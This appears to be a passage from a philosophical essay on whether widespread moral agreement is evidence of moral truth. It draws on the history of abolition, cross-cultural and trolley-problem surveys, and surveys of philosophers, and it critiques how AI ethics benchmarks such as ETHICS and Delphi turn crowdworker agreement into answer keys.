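| Origins | Societies with little contact and different interests reach the same view | The view spreads along routes of trade, conquest and diplomacy |
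| Response | People accept arguments that go against their interests, and keep the view when pressure ends | People accept what suits them, and change back when incentives change |

If the historical evidence favoured facts and arguments on every count as the source of the agreement, it would show that the agreement came from the kind of process that convergentists and Rossians trust. It would not prove that there are independent moral facts, because antirealists also think that people respond to information and dislike inconsistency. Evidence that the agreement came from interest, power or imitation would weaken all of these views, though it would weaken a realism like Arvan's less.

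Historians may not yet be able to say which process was at work. Rehren and Blunden (2024) hold that "we have no idea if moral reasoning causes moral progress", as they put it in the title of *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*.

### Why people changed their minds about slavery

The timing of abolition is a problem for Huemer's account. Hopster draws on historical work by Pleasants, who found that people disputed the morality of slavery well before the abolitionist movement gained strength. Campaigns succeeded only once a market economy with wage labour offered a competitive alternative to slavery. If people needed only to perceive that slavery was wrong, it is puzzling that the earlier arguments persuaded so few. Huemer's account allows for a delay of centuries, but it would allow for almost any delay, so the date of abolition gives it little support.

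Wage labour could have changed opinion in two ways. It may have made it convenient to condemn slavery, in which case opinion simply followed interest. Or it may have removed an obstacle to thinking clearly, since people who believe they can't do without a practice have little wish to hear arguments against it. The timing of the change can't show which explanation is right, because both predict that opinion would change as wage labour spread. *The dynamics of moral progress* treats changes in belief and changes in institutions as deeply intertwined, and finds the main cause of progress in people's social, economic and epistemic conditions. Improved epistemic conditions support the convergentists' view, because they put people in a better position to know and judge, but social and economic causes give it less support.

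Countries mostly did not reach their present agreement that slavery is wrong independently. Huemer charts abolition in 49 countries, but these represent far fewer than 49 separate discoveries, since countries copied, bargained with and coerced each other. In the Confederate states, Lincoln's proclamation freeing the slaves took effect because the Union army won the war, not because the slave owners had changed their minds. The earlier acceptance of slavery arose in more scattered places, but the profits of forced labour explain it well enough.

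There is better evidence that some people responded to facts and arguments. In Massachusetts in 1780, an enslaved woman later known as Elizabeth Freeman heard a public reading of the state constitution, which said that all men are born free and equal. She sued for her freedom on that ground and won. She clearly stood to gain, but the court had to apply to her a principle that free citizens had written for themselves. Cofnas suspects that the judges listened because Massachusetts already had a strong abolitionist movement, so public opinion may have mattered as well as consistency. Abolitionists also distributed drawings of the conditions on slave ships. These appealed to feeling, but many people also learned from them what the conditions were.

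People whose opinions ran against their interests are especially informative. George Washington and Thomas Jefferson owned slaves but supported eventual abolition. Cofnas cites them to show that owners could feel empathy for the people they enslaved, but their opinions are also evidence against explaining the change in opinion about slavery by self-interest alone. Interest seems to have affected their conduct more than their opinions. Washington's will, for example, provided for freeing his slaves only after his wife's death.

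The old agreement about slavery and the present one therefore have different explanations. Greed, false beliefs and the exclusion of enslaved people explain nearly all of the old agreement. Economic change and force explain much of the present one, but so do better information, consistent reasoning and the testimony of formerly enslaved people. For a convergentist or a Rossian, that makes the present agreement much better evidence than the old one. A realist like Huemer needs a further reason to think that better information and consistent reasoning lead towards moral facts independent of us, and the history of abolition does not provide one.

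Most people today also give up little by condemning slavery, because they do not knowingly depend on it. Hopster notes that slavery is still widespread despite the laws against it. A survey of people who could profit from it would be a harder test of the agreement than a survey of everyone else.

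## How much agreement there is, and on which judgements

Ross expected people to agree more firmly on which considerations count, such as promises and injuries, than on what to do when those considerations conflict. Researchers have collected evidence on both kinds of agreement, though seldom from the same people. They have found that people agree almost unanimously on some broad values and split almost evenly over some verdicts.

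### Values that most societies share

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) searched descriptions of 60 societies for seven values. They theorised that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, so they expected every society to approve of helping family, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly, and respecting other people's property.

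The descriptions came from an archive of anthropologists' reports. The 60 societies were a random sample from six regions of the world, designed partly to avoid treating societies that had influenced each other as separate cases. Two of the researchers read 3,460 paragraphs and recorded any that described one of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third person, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the relevant paragraphs, and the three resolved their disagreements. In 961 of their 962 observations, people regarded the behaviour as good. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired a person for stealing openly because it showed a lack of fear. Seven other paragraphs showed that the Chuuk approved of respecting property.

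The coders found approval of respect for property in 90% of the societies, but approval of fair division in only 15%. The absence of a value from the reports does not show that a society disapproved of it, because the anthropologists who wrote them had not set out to record these seven values. The coders tended to find more of the values in societies with more paragraphs in the archive. They counted fair division only where it settled or prevented a dispute, and left out general praise of sharing, which was common.

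Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the search to 256 societies by computer. They drew up a list of words for each value, such as "clan" for family and "ownership" for property, and had a program count them in 9,653 paragraphs. These are the percentages of societies in which the human coders and the program found each value:

| Value | 60 societies, human coders | Same 60 societies, program | 196 more societies, program |
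|---|---|---|---|
| Helping family | 78% | 88% | 78% |
| Helping one's group | 73% | 95% | 88% |
| Returning favours and injuries | 72% | 88% | 69% |
| Bravery (for the program, also generosity) | 53% | 92% | 78% |
| Respect for superiors | 58% | 92% | 81% |
| Fair division | 15% | 58% | 43% |
| Respect for property | 90% | 85% | 76% |

The program was much less accurate than human coders. Of the paragraphs it processed from the original 60 societies, human coders had marked 138 as approving of helping family. The program picked out 579, including only 110 of those 138. Alfano and colleagues accept that it overestimates how common the values are, but they argue that it probably overestimates by about as much in the other 196 societies. Since the listed words were about as frequent there as in the original 60, they conclude that the values are probably about as common too. That is reasonable,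 but the hand coding is still better evidence, because a word count can't show whether people approve of something or only talk about it.

These values are also very broad. Curry and colleagues noticed considerable variation in who could own what, including whether people could own each other. A slave society that punished theft would count as respecting property, so societies can agree on this value and disagree completely about slavery. Fairness is similarly broad. In a comment published with the study, the psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another. The player who worked more thought it fairer to split the earnings in proportion to work, while the other thought equal shares were fairer.

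Cruelty is not on the list. In another comment, the psychologist Paul Bloom objects that hitting people may be more central to morality than bravery or property, and suspects that people anywhere in the world would blame someone who punched a stranger. Curry and colleagues reply that people condemn some harm but approve of harm done as punishment or in self-defence. Neither view casts doubt on the judgement that cruelty for fun is wrong, but the study did not measure how widely people share that judgement.

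A few societies seem to lack one of the values. Alfano and colleagues quote reports that the !Kung San of southern Africa attach no value to fighting or to brave, aggressive masculinity, that Bedouin take pride in stealing an enemy's cattle, and that Pashtun adults encourage children to steal. Alfano and colleagues think such cases mostly show one value competing with another, since a successful thief displays courage. Ross could say the same, because a *prima facie* duty still exists when something outweighs it. But if researchers explain every exception this way, no report could count against the claim that a value is universal. The !Kung San seem instead not to share the value.

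The 60-society study could not measure how people resolved conflicts between values. Curry and colleagues report only an impression that societies ranked the values differently. Family seemed to come before group in some societies and after it in others, and the duty of revenge sometimes gave way to solidarity. David Wong, the pluralistic relativist, gives an example from within Confucianism. Confucius held that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, but Xunzi later held that a son should follow righteousness rather than his father.

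All this is roughly what Ross would expect. We should also expect it if the values are just rules any group needs to cooperate, in which case the 60 societies are not 60 independent judges.

### Verdicts on who should live

The largest collection of moral verdicts comes from a website called the Moral Machine. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors to the site saw a self-driving car about to crash and chose which of two groups would die. The researchers varied the groups to measure how much each of nine features affected people's choices.

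Visitors most strongly preferred to save humans rather than pets, more lives rather than fewer, and the young rather than the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones, so they chose the young roughly three times in four. Nearly half a million people also answered questions about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. None of these traits divided them into groups with opposite preferences. For example, both men and women preferred to save women, though the preference was stronger among women.

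Countries differed more in how much weight people gave each feature. The researchers sorted 130 countries into three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The preference for humans over pets was weaker in the Southern cluster, mainly Latin American countries and places with French influence.

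Some of the shared preferences are hard to accept as moral truths. Visitors preferred, though less strongly, to save executives over homeless people and athletes over overweight people. One of the strongest preferences, for saving younger people, conflicts with a German ethics commission's 2017 ruling that self-driving cars must not choose between people by personal features such as age. Visitors could only pick one group or the other, so they could not say that a feature should not count. The experiment shows which way people lean when they have to choose, and even someone who thought age irrelevant would have added to the totals. Other researchers have since used these preferences to score AI systems.

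The website also offered three versions of the trolley problem. In Switch, a man can divert a runaway trolley from five workers to a track where it will kill one. In Loop, he can divert it to a track where it will hit one worker, whose body will stop it before it reaches the five. In Footbridge, he can stop it only by pushing a large man in front of it. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed answers from 70,000 people.

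A simple way to express how much people agree is the chance that two people picked at random give the same answer. If a proportion *p* would sacrifice the one, this chance is *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Using the average percentages across the 42 countries gives:

| Case | Would sacrifice one to save five | Chance that two people agree |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 81% | 69% |
| Loop | 72% | 60% |
| Footbridge | 51% | 50% |

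People split evenly over whether to sacrifice one person in Footbridge, so two people chosen at random agree only half the time. Yet in all 42 countries, people were most willing to make the sacrifice in Switch, less willing in Loop and least willing in Footbridge.

The sample was far from representative, since participants found the website themselves and about a third were young, college-educated men. Evidence from other groups is more limited. *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments* compares Russian and Western participants and reports that both groups thought harm was worse when it was a means rather than a side effect, when it came from acting rather than failing to act, and when it involved physical contact. *Small-scale utilitarianism* found that acceptance of sacrificing one person to save several was high in a Nicaraguan farming population, so willingness to make the sacrifice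 is not limited to people who answer moral dilemmas online.

Awad and colleagues think the shared ranking reflects basic features of human thought rather than culture. One of those features may be a special aversion to using physical force on someone. If we doubt that touching a victim makes killing any worse, we should regard part of the worldwide agreement as a shared bias. A defender of the ranking can reply that Footbridge also involves using a person as a means, which many philosophers think is a reason against an act.

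Some of the differences between countries may also have little to do with moral reasoning. People were less willing to sacrifice one person to save five in countries where it is hard to form new relationships, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.67 for the three cases. Awad and colleagues suggest that people who endorse the sacrifice seem less trustworthy, and that this matters more where friends are hard to replace. If so, fear of losing friends produces some of the agreement within those countries.

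### How much intentions matter

Most people in industrial societies think it is worse to harm someone on purpose than by accident. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues tested whether this holds elsewhere in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (2016). They questioned 322 people in ten societies: eight small-scale ones, a rural Western community and Los Angeles. Each participant heard stories in which someone struck a person, poisoned a well, took another person's bag or ate a forbidden food. In some versions the person acted deliberately or had a motive, and in others the act was an accident or the person had a reason to avoid it.

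Participants judged how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and what it would do to the person's reputation, each on a five-point scale. Intention or motive made the odds of a one-point-harsher judgement about five times as high overall, 20 times as high for theft and seven times as high for poisoning, but only 1.5 times as high for the food taboo. The effect was largest in the two Western communities. The researchers found no significant overall effect among the Himba of southern Africa or on the Fijian island of Yasawa, where custom discourages people from speculating about what others are thinking.

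Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, argue against concluding that some societies do not think intentions matter. In a further set of stories, people in all ten societies treated some reasons for hitting a person, including self-defence and putting out a fire, as at least a partial excuse. The societies differed in which reasons they accepted and for which wrongs. People in parts of Madagascar, for example, believe that incest brings disaster whether or not the couple knew they were related, but they expect only an apology and repayment from someone who breaks a neighbour's bucket by accident, and punish someone who does it deliberately.

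Some of the variation may come from people answering different questions. Barrett and Saxe discuss a survey of historical records in which 16 of 38 societies had at least one rule that ignored intention, usually for killings. Many such rules are about compensating the victim's family. A person can think that a killer's family must pay even if the death was an accident, and still think worse of a murderer than of someone who killed by accident.

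There seems to be very wide agreement that intentions matter for at least some wrongs. Agreement is much narrower on how much they matter, or on whether they matter for a particular wrong such as theft.

Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, found that people also condemn a wrong less severely if it happened long ago or far away, or if local authorities accept it. The effect of authority is a problem for treating agreement as evidence, because when leaders approve of a practice, as they did of slavery, their approval weakens everybody's objections at once.

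### What moral philosophers agree on

Two surveys suggest that philosophers agree on many practical ethical questions, despite their reputation for disagreement. The first recruited participants through popular philosophy websites and used the answers of 364 people with a master's degree or doctorate in philosophy, about nine in ten of whom worked in ethics. The second, which had similar results, invited 136 ethicists at 28 randomly chosen American universities and colleges, and 48 took part.

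In the first survey, 91% thought abortion should generally be legal in the first three months of pregnancy and 82.5% in the next three, but only 51% in the last three. Among specialists, 85% thought capital punishment should be illegal and 78% thought physician-assisted death was morally permissible. In the second survey, 98% thought governments were justified in allowing same-sex marriage. Everyone condemned chattel slavery, and over 97% condemned torture as a punishment. Only a small minority of the roughly 100 issues divided respondents evenly, including whether to keep animals in zoos and whether to favour applicants by race or gender.

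These percentages include only people who took a side, which makes agreement look greater. If 60 people out of 100 say yes, 15 say no and 25 are undecided, the result is 80% in favour. Participation was also voluntary, and only about a third of the ethicists invited to the second survey replied.

A bigger worry is that liberals outnumbered conservatives by about ten to one, so shared politics may explain much of the agreement. One defence of the surveys is that conservatives did not answer as a bloc. In the first survey, 80% of them wanted background checks for all gun sales, and 47% thought capital punishment should be illegal. But politics made a large difference to some answers. Only 11% of conservatives in that survey thought early abortion should generally be legal, compared with 91% of all respondents who took a side. In the second survey, 75% of conservatives thought so, but nearly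 all of its percentages for conservatives are multiples of a quarter or a third, so they probably come from three or four people.

A better argument for independence is that the same philosophers disagreed about moral theory, including which theory is correct and what justifies punishment. If a utilitarian and a follower of Kant both condemn factory farming, they may have reached the verdict by different routes. However, philosophers also choose theories that fit the verdicts they already accept. Ross, for example, openly rejected Moore's theory because of what it implied about promises. To find out which came first, a survey would have to follow philosophers over time and record whether their verdicts changed when their theories did.

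The surveys still matter for McGrath's argument from disagreement among equals, which she applied to capital punishment among other topics. If five or six specialists oppose capital punishment for each one who supports it, a person who gives every specialist equal weight has some reason to lean towards the majority. That reason is weaker if much of the majority comes from shared politics.

### Whether the judgements are stable

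A survey can find agreement that would have disappeared if the researchers had asked the questions differently. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this by giving people moral cases in different orders. People who read a case like Footbridge first were more likely to judge it and Switch alike than people who read Switch first. The order affected professional philosophers at least as much as other academics. In later experiments, telling people to stop and reflect did not reduce the effect, and the effect was no smaller among philosophers who called themselves experts on the issue or said they already had a stable opinion.

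These results are evidence against the idea that philosophical training removes such errors. They also weaken Ross's and Rawls's reasons for trusting careful judges about this kind of case.

Joshua Knobe, a philosopher who also runs psychology experiments, has argued from a wider range of studies that people's intuitions are surprisingly stable across demographic groups and situations. The two findings are compatible because order can change the answers of people who are nearly undecided, as many seem to be about Footbridge, without changing which of two cases most people find worse. The 42-country study presented its three cases in random order, so order alone can't explain why people everywhere ranked them the same way. A change of order is also unlikely to make people approve of cruelty for fun.

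### Whether actual disagreement counts against realism

Convergentists expect moral disagreement to disappear in ideal conditions. Philosophers have mostly argued about this without empirical research, but John Doris and Alexandra Plakias looked for actual disagreements that better information and reasoning would not remove. In *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, Fitzpatrick (2014) describes and replies to their two main examples.

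One example of moral disagreement comes from the "culture of honour" in the American South, which Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen studied. White Southerners were more likely than white Northerners to call violence "extremely justified" as a response to an insult. Nisbett and Cohen also tested how employers responded to two fictitious job applicants, one who had killed a man in a brawl after the man boasted of sleeping with his fiancée, and one who had stolen a car when his family badly needed money. Southern employers were more sympathetic to the killer than to the thief, while Northern employers treated them alike. Doris and Plakias saw no sign that the two sides disagreed about the facts, or that either was irrational or had a personal interest in the answer.

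The other example is a story about a town where a riot will kill many people unless the authorities punish someone for a murder. They don't know who did it, so they frame an innocent man. In an unpublished study, American students of European descent tended to say the authorities had acted wrongly, while Chinese students tended to say they had done the right thing. The two groups gave similar answers about how much suffering the punishment and the riot would cause.

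Critics have questioned whether these are real moral disagreements. Southerners may be more willing to forgive violence without thinking it is right more often. Fitzpatrick points out that the Chinese students blamed the townspeople for what happened to the innocent man, which suggests that the students also thought it was bad. On his reading, both groups valued individual liberty and a peaceful community but weighed them differently. He also complains that Doris and Plakias ignored evidence of agreement, such as John Mikhail's finding that judgements and norms about battery are strikingly similar across cultures.

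Fitzpatrick's main reply relies on a psychological theory that Stephen Stich, one of Doris's collaborators, developed with Chandra Sripada. On this theory, children absorb their community's norms without noticing, and then apply them quickly and emotionally. People often can't explain the resulting judgements. For instance, someone may be certain that consensual incest between siblings is wrong but unable to say why. Many realists think we discover moral truths by reflective equilibrium, but Fitzpatrick argues that most people hardly ever use this method. The students and the Southerners were therefore reporting only the judgements they would start from if they reflected, so their disagreement is little evidence of whether they would still disagree afterwards.

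Robson (2022), in *Magistrates, Mobs, and Moral Disagreement*, makes the stronger claim that people's answers to the story of the mob reveal defects, such as partiality, which ideal judges would not have. He also thinks we should expect disagreement between cultures even if realism is true, because individuals and groups differ in their moral development and rely on different models of morality.

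If these replies succeed, they also weaken the evidence from agreement, though their proponents do not stress this. A judgement that people absorbed from their community without reflection is no better as evidence when everyone shares it. If the students' disagreement about framing an innocent man is weak evidence about ideal judges, 81% agreement on Switch is equally weak. A realist who dismisses unreflective disagreement should therefore also set aside most surveys that find agreement. Similarly, if a defect such as partiality disqualifies the students, we have to check for it among people who agree as well.

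It seems better to look at people who have reflected. Brian Leiter, another philosopher who doubts moral realism, thinks the long history of disagreement among philosophers is the clearest evidence against it, because they come closest to ideal conditions. The surveys of philosophers partly support him. Participants split over moral theory, the part of ethics they have studied most systematically, but largely agreed about assisted dying and capital punishment. A realist who expects reflection to settle practical questions before theoretical ones could accept these results fairly easily. McGrath, whose realism does not predict convergence, would not need to explain either the split or the agreement.

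### Whether people agree more on considerations than on verdicts

Much of the evidence fits Ross's prediction. The societies in the archive seem to share values but rank them differently. People in all ten of Barrett's societies gave some weight to a person's reasons, but disagreed about when those reasons excuse an act. The Chinese and American students apparently cared about the same two goods but chose differently between them.

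The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the claims about considerations are much weaker. The ethnographers' reports show only that somebody in a society approved of a value. A society can count as sharing that value without having any particular view on how much it matters or to whom it applies, but a verdict has to settle both. We would therefore find more agreement on considerations even if Ross were wrong about how people know them.

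People also agree about some verdicts. The philosophers were unanimous about slavery, and four people in five would divert the trolley in Switch. This is consistent with Ross's view, on which people should agree less about verdicts as two considerations become more equal, but still agree that both count.

Researchers could test this by asking the same people about both. They would recruit representative samples from many societies, including small-scale ones, and use versions of the promise case. The promise would be trivial in some versions and to attend a friend's wedding in others, and the stranger's injuries would range from a sprained ankle to a broken back. Some participants would read that the traveller had made no promise at all. If 70% would go on to the wedding after promising and only 30% without a promise, the promise has changed many people's verdicts. That difference is better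 evidence that the promise counts for them than their answers when asked whether promises matter. Ross predicts a difference in the same direction in every society.

The study would also need features that probably should not count, such as whether the injured stranger is rich. The Moral Machine's visitors favoured executives over homeless people, so wealth might well affect verdicts in every society. If it did, that would show that a consideration can influence people everywhere without being a moral reason. The researchers could then tell participants which features had affected their answers, show them the best arguments on each side and ask whether each feature ought to count. Ross would expect people to still think the promise should count and to be embarrassed that wealth had affected their answers. If people in some societies understood what a promise is, thought about it carefully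 and still gave it no weight, that would count against his view far more than any disagreement about the ankle.

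## How ethics benchmarks for AI turn agreement into correct answers

Builders of ethics benchmarks have usually asked people for moral judgements and counted an answer as correct if enough of them gave it. They therefore have to decide whom to ask, what to ask and how much agreement is enough. Builders of an arithmetic benchmark don't have to make these decisions, because they can work out the correct answers themselves.

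ETHICS, a benchmark from 2020, is a good example because its builders described these decisions in detail. In *Is ETHICS about ethics?* (2024), Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin say it is probably the most cited dataset for testing what language models know about ethics. Papers still cite it, including *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026).

### Building the ETHICS answer key

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, wanted to know how well language models could predict widely shared moral judgements. They collected more than 130,000 examples in five categories: commonsense morality, justice, deontology (which stresses rules and duties), virtue ethics (which stresses character) and utilitarianism. They made the short commonsense items in four steps:

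1. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, passed a qualification test and then wrote pairs of scenarios one or two sentences long. In one scenario the narrator does something clearly wrong, and in the other something that is not clearly wrong.
2. Five workers labelled each scenario again.
3. The researchers kept a scenario if at least four of the five gave the same label, and threw out the rest.
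4. The label they agreed on became the correct answer, and a model gets the item right by predicting it.

The workers were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Britain. Longer items came from a Reddit forum where people describe something they have done and other users vote on whether they were in the wrong. One poster was an unemployed engineer who had spent a month pretending to have a job and sitting in a library. The researchers used only posts with at least 100 votes and at least 95% agreement.

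The question and the required agreement differed between categories:

| Category | What people judged | Agreement required |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality, short | Whether the narrator clearly should not have done it | 4 of 5 workers |
| Commonsense morality, long | Whether the poster was in the wrong | 95% of at least 100 votes |
| Justice | Whether a reason for treating someone differently, or a claim about what someone deserves, is reasonable | 4 of 5 workers |
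| Deontology | Whether an excuse for refusing a request, or a supposed duty of a role, is reasonable | 4 of 5 workers |
| Virtue ethics | Whether a character trait fits what someone did | 3 of 3 workers |
| Utilitarianism | Which of two scenarios is more pleasant for the person in it | A majority of 7 workers |

Hendrycks and colleagues avoided divisive subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment, and removed Reddit posts that were highly political or sexual. They kept about 1,000 posts that had split the voters, but left them unlabelled and used them to test whether a model could tell contentious cases from clear ones. Given one post of each kind, the best of the 2020 models was more uncertain about the contentious one only 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

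### What selecting for agreement does

Agreement in ETHICS is high largely because its builders asked for clear cases and then discarded the unclear ones. The high agreement is therefore weak evidence of how much people agree on moral questions in general. This selection is fine for testing whether models know uncontroversial opinions, but it matters to anyone who reads the labels as moral truths.

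Items about cruelty for fun, or about breaking a minor promise to help an accident victim, would easily pass the selection, but one about the wedding and the sprained ankle would probably fail. The answer key therefore contains the kind of verdict that Ross thought most probable, and almost nothing about how to weigh nearly equal duties.

Suppose someone had used the same method in a slave society, with free people as the labellers. While nearly all of them accepted slavery, the benchmark's correct answer would have been that buying a slave is not wrong. Once abolitionists had persuaded half of them, the builders would have dropped the item as too divisive. It would have returned with the opposite label only after most labellers had come to condemn slavery, so a model could not have gained a point for condemning it before then.

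Five labellers are also too few to exclude every contested item. If people are evenly divided on an item, at least four of five randomly chosen workers will give the same answer 37.5% of the time, and chance will decide which answer it is. ETHICS probably contains few such items, because its writers were trying to be clear. The Reddit rule is much stricter, since an evenly divided population would almost never produce 95 matching votes out of 100. But those votes may not be independent, because users can read each other's comments before they vote.

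Some of the labels record what workers thought other people would say or feel, rather than the workers' own moral judgements. In the justice items, workers marked a justification as reasonable if they could easily imagine an everyday reasonable person giving it. Workers also ranked scenarios by how pleasant a typical American would find them. An opponent of slavery in a slave society could have truthfully answered that an everyday person would defend slavery. Agreement on questions like these is good evidence of common opinion, but it is evidence of moral truth only if common opinion is itself evidence of moral truth.

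Hendrycks and colleagues made one check outside the original countries, asking ten English-speaking workers in India to judge each short commonsense item in the test set. The workers' majority view matched the key 93.9% of the time, and the researchers suspected that many of the mismatches came from idioms and misunderstandings. However, the Indian workers saw only items on which the first group had agreed, so the result does not show how often the two groups would agree on moral questions not selected in this way.

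### Delphi and the jar of marbles

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes Delphi, a language model trained on people's moral judgements. A user could type in an act and get a verdict. For example, Delphi called killing a bear wrong, but killing one to save a child okay. Its training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, had about 1.7 million examples from earlier datasets, including the short commonsense items from ETHICS. The researchers kept the judgements that crowdworkers had given in those datasets. On examples it had not seen, Delphi gave the recorded judgement 92.8% of the time.

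They say that they only meant to describe moral opinion, and that their method is useful whether or not there are objective moral truths. In a revised version of the paper that replies to critics, they suggest to realists that combining many moral judgements might lead towards moral truth. They compare this to guessing the number of marbles in a jar, where one person's guess may be far off but the average of many guesses is often close. They add that antirealists can treat the judgements as a first approximation to the material from which people construct morality.

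Averaging people's guesses of how many marbles are in a jar works when their errors are independent and as likely to be too high as too low. Suppose the jar holds 1,000 marbles and a single guess typically misses by about 300 in either direction. The average of 100 independent guesses will typically miss by about 300 / √100 = 30. But if the jar's thick glass makes people guess 200 too high on average, the average of 100 guesses will be near 1,200, and the average of a million will be almost exactly 1,200, because adding guesses reduces the random errors but not the shared one.

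A prejudice that most crowdworkers share would act like the thick glass. Jiang and colleagues admit that their method is open to such prejudices, and they recommend combining it with general principles of justice, as Rawls did in his later work. They also tested Delphi on statements that particular groups have the rights listed in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It rejected 1.3% of these statements, and about 6% of those about groups defined by socio-economic status. When the statements said that people *should* have the rights, it rejected only 0.2%. The researchers note that the Declaration prohibits slavery even though this excludes the opinion of anyone who supports slavery. Anyone who suspects a shared error about the marbles can empty the jar and count them. To look for shared moral errors, the researchers used the Declaration, a standard that a majority of their workers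 could not overrule.

The 1.7 million examples also represent far fewer separate judgements. About 87% come from one dataset, Social Chemistry, in which workers wrote 292,000 rules of thumb, so each rule produced about five examples. A program made some of these by reversing rules. It could turn "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" and mark the new version as false. The examples also cover an enormous range of situations, whereas the marble guessers all look at one jar. To average moral judgements in the same sense, researchers would need many people to judge each act.

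Moral labels also differ from marble guesses because most are yes or no, while a guess of 990 marbles is wrong but nearly right. Averaging the labels gives a proportion, such as 60% who call an act wrong, and somebody has to turn this into a verdict. If the majority decides, Condorcet's theorem applies, and a bigger crowd is more likely to be right only if its members are more likely to be right than wrong.

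Antirealists differ over what crowdworkers' opinions can show. A constructivist can start from them, and a relativist can use them to learn about a particular group's norms. Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi mainly reflects the United States in this century. Adding judgements from many other societies might produce an average that describes no society's norms. For an error theorist, no number of judgements approximates a correct answer about what is wrong. People with any of these views can use Delphi's data as a record of opinion. To use it as an answer key, a realist has to show that the workers are reliable and a constructivist has to show that the workers would keep their opinions in better conditions, and collecting more labels of the same kind shows neither.

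### Whether a benchmark needs moral facts

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) argue in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* that no benchmark can measure how ethical a system is. A benchmark needs a ground truth to compare answers with, so anyone who builds one for ethics assumes that there are moral facts and that people can discover them. Philosophers dispute these assumptions. If moral realism is false, LaCroix and Luccioni argue, a benchmark can measure only something else, such as how well a system's answers match people's preferences or conventions.

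The argument shows that benchmark builders need to defend an assumption, but it doesn't show that benchmarks are impossible. Realism may be true even if it is contested. In 2022 LaCroix and Luccioni called it incoherent to ask how we know whether a system's decision is "in fact" moral. In the 2025 journal version, they say that asking this begs the question at best and is incoherent at worst, and they stress that they are not arguing for or against realism.

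In the journal version, LaCroix and Luccioni also consider the objection that researchers might be able to test moral answers even if there are no moral facts. Unicorns don't exist, but researchers can still test whether a program distinguishes pictures of unicorns from pictures of horses. LaCroix and Luccioni reply that the pictures are real, and that people broadly agree about what counts as a unicorn. If there are no moral facts, they argue, researchers can have accurate data about moral conventions but not about morality. They concede that one could perhaps benchmark conventions.

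This concession covers much of the stated aim of ETHICS, which its builders described as predicting widespread moral judgements. But they also named the benchmark ETHICS and said it tested "knowledge of basic concepts of morality". LaCroix and Luccioni worry that a company could advertise a high score as proof that its product is more ethical than a competitor's, and so win unearned trust. They would prefer researchers to talk about values and say which ones they mean and whose they are. This would make such advertising harder, but, as they acknowledge, it would not settle which values a system ought to have, since a system could be perfectly aligned with the values of slave owners.

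Their other argument is meant to work even if realism is true. A system may meet an unlimited variety of situations, including rare and dangerous ones, and no dataset can contain them all. This is a real problem, as Delphi shows. It said that genocide was wrong but that it was okay "if it creates jobs", and that torturing a cat in secret was cruel but that it was okay if others didn't see it. Almost everyone agrees that these acts are wrong, so the fault was probably in what Delphi had learned and not in its workers' opinions. The argument gives a good reason not to infer from a high score that a system will judge well everywhere. It does not show that the benchmark's questions lack correct answers, because a system could answer them all correctly and still fail in situations they don't cover.

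### How convergentists and Rossians could reply

A convergentist who holds the constitutive version can accept that a benchmark's answer key needs correct answers but deny that this requires moral realism. LaCroix and Luccioni describe a realist's facts as independent of "me and my views", but what ideal judges would agree on can also be independent of any actual person's views. The convergentist can cite agreement that has survived criticism and new information as evidence of which answers are correct.

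The ETHICS labels have not been tested in that way. Workers judged a sentence or two, and the method did not include giving them arguments for the other side. This may not matter for an item about kicking a dog, since it is hard to think of an argument that would change many minds, but it could matter a lot for claims about what people deserve. A convergentist would want researchers to show labellers the best objections to their answers and report how many labels stay the same.

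On Ross's account, the labels can also serve as data for moral theory. But passing a qualification test for writing scenarios is weak evidence of the thoughtfulness he required. A benchmark also makes convictions hard to revise, because a model that disagrees with the answer key loses the point even if the key is wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they had no plans to update their benchmark.

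A Rossian might also prefer items that ask what a person still owes after refusing a request with a good excuse. The deontology items come closest to Ross's subject. In one, somebody asks another person to walk a dog, and the excuses include that the dog had a walk half an hour ago and that the neighbours don't walk theirs. The labels record which excuses are good enough to justify refusing, but not whether the request still counts for something when the excuse is good, as Ross thought a broken promise does. Builders could ask whether the person who refuses owes the other an apology or some further help.

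Each account makes a benchmark's answer key depend on a claim about the labellers, instead of on the bare assumption that there are moral facts. Researchers could partly test these claims.

### Opinions about dilemmas

LaCroix and Luccioni reserve some of their strongest criticism for using the Moral Machine's data as an answer key, so that a self-driving car scores well if its choices match those of the website's visitors. They object that how a certain set of people answered certain questions on average is a sociological fact. Treating it as a moral fact means inferring what a car ought to do from what people say they want it to do. The Moral Machine researchers presented their results as descriptive, but LaCroix and Luccioni point out that several of them also used the data to propose a system that makes ethical decisions by voting.

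Critics are right that no survey result by itself implies anything about what ought to happen. But someone who uses agreement as evidence can add the premise that people are usually right about questions of this kind, and critics then have to dispute that premise. It is hard to believe for the Moral Machine, whose visitors preferred sparing executives to sparing homeless people, but much easier to believe for simpler judgements, such as that kicking a dog for fun is wrong.

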